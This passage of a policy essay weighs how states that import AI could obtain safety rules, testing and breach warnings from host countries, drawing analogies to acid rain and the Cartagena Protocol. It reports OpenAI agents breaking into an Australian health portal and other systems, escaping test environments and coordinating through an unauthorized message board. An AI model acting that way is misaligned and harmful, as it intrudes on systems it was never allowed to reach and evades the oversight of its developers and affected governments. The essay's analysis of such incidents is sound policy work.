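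OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and told the Australian government on 10 September. In *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, Stone (2026) counted 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 to the warning, 84 in all. OpenAI sent the warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard only nine days after it arrived, so Australia caused some of the delay itself.

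The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the information was not particularly sensitive and had not been behind "a particularly high fence" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). Officials still had to investigate, close the portal and move its data to safer systems. When Stone asked what the response had cost, nobody could say.

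A victim state's larger problem is that it may not know it has been harmed. Swedish and Norwegian scientists could measure the acid in their own rain and trace it to Britain. By contrast, Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion, and ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. Stone pointed out that the companies hold almost all the evidence about such incidents. A state that depends on the source for evidence is in a weaker position than the farmers below Trail, who could see their crops dying.

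### What Australia could and could not demand

Australia was able to demand and get an explanation and an apology from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. In October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to members of parliament and described new safeguards, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

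Punishing the company was harder. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted Australia to prosecute it. But the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that the offence of unauthorized access is hard to apply to agents. An agent cannot have intent because it has no legal personality, so a prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had intent or knowledge. This will be very hard when nobody at the company told the agent to break in.

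An official review later suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and did not take reasonable steps to stop it. This would hold companies to something like due diligence and remove most of the difficulty about intent. Other countries also lack such a law, and Rossini wrote in December, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for model developers.

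Australia did not have much of a case against the United States either. The no-harm rule covers only significant harm, and Albanese called the direct effects minor. OpenAI is a private company, so the American government would be responsible only for its own failure to take care. Another possible claim, discussed on EJIL: Talk!, is that an intrusion violates a state's sovereignty if it infringes that state's territorial integrity or interferes with inherently governmental functions. But lawyers have not settled whether such a violation requires intent. Australia would also need a court to hear the case, and the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

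Australia's best leverage was that OpenAI wanted to do business there. In November the government announced that every frontier AI company operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly, or face penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The controls would apply during development as well as after release. A rule limited to products on sale would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because it was an internal model.

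The Australian government began this change of policy before it learned of the breach. In April 2026, its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) still treated existing laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks, but in July the government created an office to design national AI standards. It was also trying to attract AI investment. According to Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Marles met Altman in California in early September to discuss working together. Stone noted that OpenAI had not yet told Australia about the breach, and that Marles did not know whether Altman was aware of it then.

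### Seven countries in the grid

The table applies Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's grid to a hypothetical AI treaty that would require independent tests of frontier models before release and prompt notice to any state whose systems an AI agent has entered. It treats the EU as one country.

| | Exposure to harm | Cost of the rule | Likely role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | High | High | Intermediate | Fairly good |
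| **China** | Probably high | High | Intermediate or dragger | Mostly a guess |
| **EU** | High | Moderate | Pusher, with France less keen | Mixed |
| **Britain** | High | Moderate | Between pusher and intermediate | Mostly a guess |
| **Australia** | High | Low | Pusher | Good |
| **India** | Unclear | Low now, but may rise | Bystander for now | A guess |
| **Kenya** | Unclear | Low | Bystander | A guess |

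These ratings are much rougher than those for acid rain. OpenAI said it had warned "dozens of third parties" about its models' behaviour, but nobody has published an AI equivalent of the sulphur blame matrices. Compiling one would require the companies' logs, and OpenAI's alone amount to petabytes.

The cost to the United States is high because many of the leading developers are there. Its exposure to harm is also well documented. OpenAI's agents tried to get into US government sites as well as Australian ones, according to Stone. In June 2026 the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies jointly warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). If the American government took the harm at home less seriously than its own agencies do, it would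 behave like a dragger.

China's costs are high for the same reason as America's, and a rule that restricted open weights would raise them further. Its exposure is harder to judge. Tran describes a system in which companies file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments. This shows that officials worry about some AI harms, but they may worry more about losing control of information than about rogue agents. China could therefore be an intermediate that prefers to handle its own harms through domestic law.

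The hijacked German website is weak evidence that the EU is exposed, because it is a single case. On cost, Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the EU's AI Act to slow innovation, and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI development or moving it abroad. Companies facing a new law have an incentive to exaggerate its cost, so these answers probably overstate the resistance. Since the AI Act already imposes duties on general-purpose models sold in the EU, a treaty with similar rules would add little to companies' costs there. France would still have more to lose than most members because Mistral is based there.

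Britain shares the exposure that the five agencies described, and it declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024. Its position depends on how much it fears losing DeepMind's work and other investment, and outsiders cannot easily observe that fear.

Australia is the easiest country to classify as a victim. It has suffered a breach, has no leading developer to protect, and in September joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier models. In a Lowy Institute poll in June, 64 per cent of Australians said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Strict rules would cost Australia more if developers responded by taking their data centres elsewhere.

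India and Kenya, like Australia, have no leading developer, but they may not belong beside it in the grid, because a country's place also depends on the harm its government thinks a rule would prevent. Stanford's programme found that poorer economies worry more about losing informal jobs and about falling pay for their part of global production than about catastrophic risks. India's software and outsourcing companies employ more than five million people, many in work that AI can now do. Kenya also has reason to fear cyberattacks, since hackers disrupted its online portal for government services in 2023, though not with AI agents. Safety tests would not protect jobs, so both countries might be bystanders on this treaty but pushers on one that dealt with work.

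The grid also fits India badly because India can profit from the rivalry between the hosts. In Tran's account, swing states delay commitments, align with each power selectively and act as intermediaries. The workshop report suggests that India could trade access to its data for access to frontier models. A government with that option may prefer separate deals with the hosts to a treaty that treats all states alike.

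### Importers also gain

Norway received acid rain from British power stations and no benefits, whereas countries that import AI get benefits as well as harm, and often choose to pay for them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) cited Mozilla's report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in a single release of Firefox. Firefox users in Australia and Kenya became safer because of an American model they had not imported themselves.

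A rule that delays or restricts models therefore has a cost for importers. Suppose that, in the first pollution example, each unit of abatement also costs the importing state 3 million, because it gets useful models later or pays more for them. Its gain falls from 8 million to 5 million a unit, and the joint optimum falls from 5 units to 3.5. The most it would pay is now 12.5 million for 2.5 extra units, compared with 32 million for 4 extra units before. If each unit cost it more than 8 million, the importing state would oppose the rule.

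This objection is much weaker for agents that break into foreign systems. Australia gained nothing from the intrusion except knowledge of a flaw in its portal, and OpenAI could have reported the breach sooner without withholding any service from Australians. Importers can demand secure testing and prompt warnings without contradicting their resistance to limits on the models they use. An importer that hopes to become a host has another reason to be selective in its demands, since strict testing rules could also slow its own developers.

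### Hosts suffer much of the harm

Hugging Face, the best-known victim of a rogue agent, is an American company, and many of the complaints about chatbots have come from American users. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety (Nagle, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT’s Safety*). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (Tech Policy Press, October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California has sued over the alleged dangers of the company's agents (Business and Human Rights Centre, *California sues OpenAI over alleged risks to the public*). The courts have not yet decided whether these claims are true, but the lawsuits show that officials in the main host state see their own residents as victims.

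The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoided a licensing requirement, but Lawfare described the system that had developed by October as licensing in practice, partly because of the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models.

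Damage at home could push the United States to do more, as it pushed West Germany and Indonesia. Foreigners would benefit from any American rule that made a model safer for everyone. The American states that are suing OpenAI might also help importing states, much as New York and New England helped Canada over acid rain. But some measures protect only the United States. The US government can test a model for threats to its own networks without testing for threats to Australia's, and a consumer protection settlement may cover only American consumers.

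### Money or lost ground?

The United States and China treat AI as a source of military and economic power, so each counts any advantage a rule gives the other as a drawback. The acid rain talks also involved money and commercial competition, but no government expected smokestack scrubbers to decide the balance of power between East and West.

A cost of this kind can make an otherwise worthwhile cut not worth making. In the same example, the source gains 1 million from its first unit of abatement even without a treaty. Suppose the cut also gives a rival host an advantage, which the source's government counts as a loss of 3 million. The source then loses 2 million overall. If the rival makes the same cut, neither gains an advantage over the other, and the cut is again worthwhile.

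China's best models are mostly open, so the lag of five to twelve months that Tran reports for open models is a crude measure of the American lead. If early access under the June order delayed a release by the full 30 days, it would use up between a twelfth and a fifth of that lead. It might cause no delay if the company was still testing the model itself. The Commerce Department kept Anthropic's two models off the market for 19 days, so American officials evidently will accept some delay when they see a threat to their own country.

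Falling behind a rival probably matters more to a host than the expense of testing, although the two are hard to separate because a delayed model also earns nothing. An importing state could help pay for testing, as the Netherlands helped pay for salt storage, but it could hardly compensate the United States for falling behind China. A rule that bound both hosts would prevent most of that loss without any payment, if each could check the other's compliance. Tran doubts that they can, because neither can credibly verify the other's AI capabilities or commitments.

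## How have host countries answered calls for international AI rules?

By early December 2026 no government had put a treaty limiting frontier AI models to a vote, so neither the United States nor China had needed to accept or refuse one. Both had been responding to declarations, expert bodies and resolutions, none of which were binding. Their record is therefore weaker evidence than Britain's in 1985, when ministers rejected a treaty that set a numerical target and a deadline.

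The United States has objected far more often than China. The table sorts its main responses by the four ways to resist a rule.

| Date | Proposal | American response | Way of resisting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Declaration of the Paris AI summit | Declined to sign | Staying out | Others signed |
| Late 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Voted against | Preventing adoption, without success | Assembly adopted it |
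| February 2026 | Members of a UN scientific panel | Objected | Preventing adoption, without success | Assembly approved them |
| September 2026 | New G20 bodies to govern AI | Asked members not to create any | Preventing adoption | Leaders due to meet in December |
| September 2026 | Norwegian–Finnish call for control of frontier models | Not among the first signatories | Staying out | Open to more signatures |
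| November 2026 | Russian draft resolution on UN work on AI | Voted against | Preventing adoption, without success so far | Committee approved it; full Assembly due to vote in December |

These examples include no host country that joined an agreement without complying, because none of the texts contains an obligation that a developer could break. They also include no host country that weakened a text, but this may still have happened, since outsiders seldom see the drafting.

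### From Paris to the Security Council

About sixty countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in February 2025. The United States declined, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Britain also declined, but because its government thought the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

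Signing would have had no direct downside for the United States. Its refusal makes more sense as a way to avoid setting a precedent, as when it insisted in 1906 that it was promising Rio Grande water to Mexico only as a courtesy.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the dialogue is a yearly meeting at which governments and others exchange views. Neither can make rules. According to the UN record, a speaker for a regional bloc welcomed them as "valuable tools to continue advancing discussions on AI". If host countries weakened the outcome, they probably did so by limiting this mandate, but many governments that host no developers also prefer a panel that only advises.

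A month later the Security Council held an open debate on AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the harm that "a few countries and private companies" could do with such power over everyone else, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. Panama's foreign minister urgently called for international regulation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, replied that the United States rejected any attempt by international organizations to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly opened its Global Dialogue the next day.

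The United States then voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

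This reversal is hard to explain by abatement costs alone. American companies already led the industry in March 2024, when the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. The change of president in January 2025 explains the timing better. The acid rain dispute also depended partly on who was president, since Reagan resisted limits on sulphur and Bush proposed them. A later administration could take a different view of the same costs, although the stakes have risen since 2024.

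In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's 40 members over American objections. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that two members are Chinese and that Ukraine abstained because another is Russian. At an AI summit in New Delhi the same month, the United States again rejected global governance of AI.

Seven months later the UN panel reported on the Hugging Face break-in and described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Importing states need reports like this as much as Norway needed the OECD's sulphur study. But the panel cannot order a company to hand over its logs, so it probably has to rely on what companies and their victims disclose.

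On 23 September 2026, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control. France argued that AI was making dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This was milder than his statement a year earlier because he objected to where the talks might lead rather than to the talks themselves. China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

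The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Importing states can outvote these two hosts in the General Assembly, where neither has a veto, but the Assembly can only adopt recommendations on a subject like AI.

### The request to the G20

The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, can block a proposal. The United States also chaired the group in 2026. Before a two-day meeting that opened in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI.

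Stan thought this effective because the United States was trying to prevent the creation of institutions that might later write rules, rather than offering rules it preferred. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but in Stan's view its agreed language influences what national regulators believe they may do. That influence seems overstated, since a regulator's powers come from domestic law. Governments that want an international body can also set one up outside the G20, though the request could still deprive them of a convenient place to do it, since many of the large importing economies are members.

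Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, attended in person, and Elon Musk took part by video. Host governments have consulted their industries like this before. In 1984, for example, the chairman of Britain's electricity board went to Chequers to discuss acid rain. The companies know the technology best, but they would also bear much of the cost of a rule.

Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up to monitor threats to the global financial system, told finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat. Existing bodies can evidently keep warning about AI even if the United States stops the G20 from creating new bodies.

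### Did Trump say "globalist" or "robust"?

News organizations quote a sentence from Trump's remarks to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 differently. *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) has "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", while *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (Bloomberg, November 2026) has "robust regulation" instead. Trump rejects only international rules in the first version, but seems to reject strict domestic ones too in the second.

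"Globalist" is probably the right word. Trump had just said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful", which leaves room for some domestic rules. Earlier that month he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). The word also fits an administration that had been complaining about global governance for more than a year.

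Importing states have little to gain from either version. In the longer quotation, Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" (his administration's abbreviation for superintelligence) and added that "we won't allow that to happen". The United States could still pass a law that made models safer, and foreigners might benefit from it, but they would have no part in writing it.

### The American reasons

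Kratsios gave the fullest explanation at the Security Council in September 2025. He argued that the responsible spread of AI would raise productivity, empower individuals and transform science. He said broad overregulation would stifle innovation, encourage centralization and make it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also described "so-called 'existential risks'", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endangered progress. Trump has argued that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

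The argument about centralization is the strongest. An international body that decided who could train powerful models would hold a great deal of power, and authoritarian governments would presumably help to run it. But this is an objection to a regulator, and it is much weaker against a panel that writes reports. It hardly applies to a duty to warn Australia that an American company's AI agent has broken into an Australian computer.

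Kratsios's point about innovation is a claim about the cost of abatement, and importing states bear part of that cost. Rivalry with China is a poor reason to refuse a rule that binds both countries when each can verify the other's compliance. So far the United States has rejected global governance in general terms, without saying whether it would accept such a rule.

Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk has held up worst. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and entered other organizations' systems. By November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing talks with China on how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

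Those talks also show that the United States will coordinate on specific dangers. It seems to object mainly to permanent institutions with a general mandate, especially those where it could be outvoted. A source state with this preference can cooperate on the harms it fears while leaving other countries' complaints off the agenda.

### What has China accepted?

China has been much more welcoming in public. It signed the Paris statement. At the Security Council in September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged countries to reach a consensus on global AI governance and make AI development more inclusive. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai a year earlier. China says the organization is meant to coordinate governance and share the benefits of AI, especially with developing countries.

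None of this limits what Chinese companies may build or release. China has domestic rules on algorithms and security assessments, but it can change them whenever it likes. Neither China nor the United States has accepted a binding international limit on frontier models.

China's support for a UN role has therefore required very little of it. China voted against the Watercourses Convention in 1997, complaining that the obligations fell mostly on upstream states, and that vote may be a better guide to how it treats a demanding treaty. A treaty that required outside testing of frontier models would likewise put most of its obligations on China and the United States.

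This analogy is imperfect, because China may fear uncontrolled AI more than it feared complaints about rivers. The previous section rated China as either an intermediate or a dragger. Its diplomacy doesn't show which, because both would support talks that produce no binding rules. If China let foreign evaluators test a model before its release, that would be much stronger evidence than another speech in favour of the UN.

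Support for talks can still make limits easier to negotiate later. The Soviet Union proposed air pollution as a subject for East–West cooperation in the 1970s and vetoed specific limits, but it signed the sulphur protocol in 1985. Other governments could negotiate a numerical limit with it partly because a convention already existed. If China became willing to accept limits on AI, its support for UN forums might help in a similar way.

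China also has its own reasons to prefer those forums. Developing countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, where the United States has often been in a small minority. Many developing countries want access to technology at least as much as they want restrictions on it, and China can offer that access more easily than the United States can because its best models are mostly open.

### Norway, Finland and the frontier models

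When leaders met at the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier. On 21 September, just before the speeches began, Norway and Finland launched the most specific appeal that importing states had yet made. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it has three demands:

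- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organizations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
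- **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first demand would burden the host countries most, because nearly all the companies concerned are American or Chinese. The signatories describe the testing as mandatory but do not specify who would require it. The third demand is for the kind of institution that the United States had asked the G20 three weeks earlier not to create, though the signatories asked governments only to "explore" it.

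Twenty-two leaders signed at first, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Several of these countries were victims in the earlier disputes. Norway suffered from British sulphur, the Netherlands from French salt, Canada from American power stations and Singapore from Indonesian smoke. They probably signed because they are small or medium-sized countries that depend on trade and have long needed the consent of stronger or better-placed neighbours, not because those disputes taught them anything about AI.

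Norway had also helped to start the 30% Club in 1983. Its members promised to cut their own sulphur emissions, so each could begin at once and set an example. Most signatories of the AI call, by contrast, have no frontier developer to restrain. They can share incident reports and pay for evaluators, but others would have to carry out most of the first demand.

Neither host signed the statement at the launch, and neither did Britain or France, which fall between host and importer. The British and French absences fit the idea that a government becomes more careful when it has AI developers or investment to protect. Germany's chancellor did sign. But a missing signature at the launch is weak evidence, because the statement remained open to other leaders. France was hardly indifferent, since it convened the Security Council meeting on frontier AI two days later. Sweden, Norway's partner in the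 acid rain campaign, was not on the first list either.

Kenya signed, which is some evidence against the earlier guess that it was a bystander, although it gave up almost nothing by signing. Perhaps it liked the second demand, which would give countries in every region access to evaluation and expertise. The signatures of Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are more surprising, because both hope to become AI powers and so might one day have to meet the demands themselves. India, also listed as a bystander in the previous section's grid, was not among the first signatories.

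### The vote on the Russian draft

In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, where every UN member can vote on economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. The vote was 79 in favour and 57 against, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release summarized in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, reports the same votes for and against but 42 abstentions. The UN's figure is presumably more reliable.

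The draft passed with 58 per cent of the votes for or against it, but only 41 per cent of the UN's 193 members supported it. The United States opposed it, as did the European Union, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland and Paraguay. The United States and China are the only host states in this comparison, so at least 55 of the 57 votes against must have come from non-host countries.

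Many of these opponents had just asked for stronger international action. Norway, Canada, Australia, eight EU countries and the European Commission had signed the September call. António Costa, the president of the European Council, had told the General Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, partly through the Global Dialogue (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026). Two months later the EU opposed a text that affirmed the UN's central role and supported the dialogue.

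Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave a different explanation. He said some states did not want the text to give priority to helping developing countries, or to express concern that a few companies and states controlled the technology. The draft stressed technology transfer, digital sovereignty and cultural and linguistic diversity. Both explanations may be partly true. Governments often give procedural reasons when they dislike the substance, and European governments were unlikely to welcome a Russian draft while Russia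 was at war with Ukraine. But the EU and Canada had already backed an ambitious role for international institutions in the September call, so they were not simply siding with American companies.

The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The complaint may refer to open-source software, since Chumakov said other delegations had accused Russia of giving it too much attention. He also said Russia had removed the most contentious passages during the negotiations. If so, critics voted against a text they had already weakened. A text promoting open technology would probably have suited China's developers better than the leading American ones, whose best models are closed.

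An American vote against a UN text is weak evidence of the country's position on AI in particular. On the same occasion, the United States was one of three countries to oppose a resolution on trade and development, and it refused to support one on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran. The EU's opposition is stronger evidence because the EU had been asking for global AI rules.

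Among countries outside the two blocs, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

The vote therefore divided importing states. Richer ones tended to want testing and incident reports, while many poorer ones were more interested in access, money and a say in decisions. The draft dealt with non-military uses of AI in development and would not have restricted any frontier model, so the vote does not show how either group would vote on a safety rule. The General Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

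### A line between Washington and Beijing

The most practical agreement of 2026 was between the two hosts, China and the United States. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) noted that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. But on 26 September both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

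Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. A week later, the talks had not yet taken place. The two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The threshold for sending a warning was also unclear.

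How useful the channel is will depend on these details. A government could keep quiet about an agent that enters a foreign database without taking personal records if the threshold is high, while officials may receive so many warnings that they miss the important ones if it is low. A government also can't warn anyone about an incident that its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach.

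The agreement fits Mitchell and Keilbach's theory of how states deal with shared harm. An American AI agent might enter a Chinese system, or a Chinese agent might enter an American one, so each government wants warnings from the other and can withhold its own if it gets none. Neither has to pay the other for warnings. The channel also does not require them to trust a third party, which probably made it easier for the United States to accept than an international institution.

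Importing states cannot offer the same exchange, because they have no frontier models to give warnings about. Australia could send the United States evidence of what an agent did to Australian computers, which American officials and companies might value. But it would send that evidence after the harm, whereas it needs early warning from the United States.

If the talks led both hosts to test models more carefully before deployment, importing states would benefit without having taken part. Warnings between the two hosts, however, would not reach those states. Under the plan Bessent described, China would hear quickly about a serious incident involving an American model, but a third country whose systems the model had entered, such as Australia, would still depend on the company or the American government to tell it.

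## Can importing countries make rules without the exporters?

In 2000, importing states obtained the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that lets a country refuse genetically modified seeds before anyone ships them. A few exporters dominated the technology and did not want it regulated in this way. The United States, the world's leading exporter of genetically modified products, has never joined the protocol.

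The protocol grew out of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which required its members to consider special rules for "living modified organisms". These are genetically modified organisms that are still alive, such as seeds and fish but not flour. American officials argued that ten years of experience had produced no evidence of serious danger, and that invasive species were doing far more damage. The members decided in 1995 to negotiate anyway.

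### The Miami Group

Six exporters, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, formed a bloc at a meeting in Miami in 1998. Rafe Pomerance had been the State Department official in charge of American policy in the talks. In *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), he explained that the bloc feared the main proposal would let an importing state require its permission for every shipment of modified grain, even grain going straight to a mill or feedlot. The Miami Group would accept such a system only for organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seeds for planting.

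Delegates from 138 governments met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 with about 30 articles still unresolved. After ten days, the European Union offered a package deal. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Session of the Open-ended Ad Hoc Working Group on Biosafety* (1999), most developing countries accepted it, as did central and eastern Europe and a group that included Japan, Norway and Switzerland. The six governments of the Miami Group refused, which prevented adoption because the negotiators worked by consensus.

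One of the six, the United States, could not have joined the protocol, which was open only to members of the parent convention. The United States had signed that convention but never ratified it. It took part in the negotiations because, as Pomerance put it, American exporters would have to meet the import requirements of the countries that did join. By contrast, when Britain refused to join the sulphur protocol in 1985, its power stations could carry on as before.

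The talks resumed in Montreal in January 2000, and delegates adopted the protocol at 4.50 in the morning on the 29th. People on both sides thought that the delay had helped them. Pomerance considered the new text far superior to anything on offer in Cartagena. For importers, the campaigner Chee, in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*, called the collapse "a blessing in disguise", because public concern about modified food had grown in the meantime. Each side did win something, as the main disputes show:

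| Subject | Position of importers or the EU | Position of the Miami Group | Text of 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grain for food, feed or processing** | Importer's consent before shipment | No consent procedure | No consent procedure, but importers may apply their own laws |
| **Shipping documents for that grain** | Identify modified grain in mixed cargoes | No such duty | Cargo "may contain" modified organisms; details postponed |
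| **Medicines for people** | Include them | Leave them out | Left out if another agreement or organization covers them |
| **Scientific uncertainty** | Importers may act despite it | Mention it only in general passages | Importers may act despite it |
| **World trade rules** | No clause preserving them | A clause preserving them | Existing rights do not change, but the protocol is not subordinate |

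The exporters' largest gain was on grain for food and feed, which makes up most of the trade in modified crops. Governments also put off deciding who pays for damage, promising only to try to settle the question within four years of their first meeting.

The wording on trade rules nearly contradicts itself, and each side could read it as a victory. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Resumed Session of the Extraordinary Meeting of the Conference of the Parties* (2000) reports that some delegates were surprised that the last dispute was about shipping documents. Others explained that the documents would cost exporters money immediately, while lawyers could argue for years about what the principles meant. An amendment with the words "may contain" settled the dispute by sparing exporters from having to keep modified and ordinary grain apart.

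### Advance consent, step by step

The consent procedure that survived applies before the first shipment of an organism that people intend to release into the importing country's environment. The Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) gives the text, which works as follows:

1. **Notice.** The exporting state notifies the importing state in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice describes the organism, the genetic change and any existing risk assessment. The exporting state must have a law requiring this information to be accurate.
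2. **Acknowledgement.** The importing state confirms receipt within 90 days. It says whether the notice seems complete, and whether it will decide under its own law or under the protocol.
3. **Risk assessment.** The importing state makes sure that someone assesses the risk scientifically. It can require the exporter to do the work and the notifier to pay for it.
4. **Decision.** Within 270 days of receiving the notice, the importing state approves the import, with or without conditions, or prohibits it. It can also ask for more information, which stops the clock, or extend the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.
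5. **Review.** The importing state can change its decision at any time if new scientific information appears. The exporter can ask it to reconsider, and must get an answer within 90 days.

If the importing state misses a deadline, its silence does not count as consent. This protects poor countries, whose officials may lack the time or training to answer. Under the Watercourses Convention, by contrast, an upstream state that has given notice of a dam can go ahead if its neighbour doesn't reply within six months.

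A similar procedure for AI would have to be much faster. Open models lag behind closed ones by an estimated five to twelve months. If an importing state took the full 270 days (about nine months) to approve an American model, its citizens might by then be able to download an equally capable open model.

### Rules that outsiders have to obey

The protocol took effect on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol*. None of the Miami Group had joined by 2006. Argentina and Canada had signed, but AMPEID's records of their treaty commitments, *Argentina* and *Canada*, still list them as non-members.

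The protocol still affects American exporters. Members can apply their import laws to American seed as they would to any other, and they must keep their trade with non-members consistent with the protocol's objective. The United States has also taken part in the Biosafety Clearing-House, the protocol's information exchange. But the protocol does not require it to notify members or check what its exporters tell them. Much of the influence came from customers anyway. Pomerance wrote in 2000 that the market was "speaking louder than any rules-based approach", as food companies responded to European shoppers who did not want modified ingredients.

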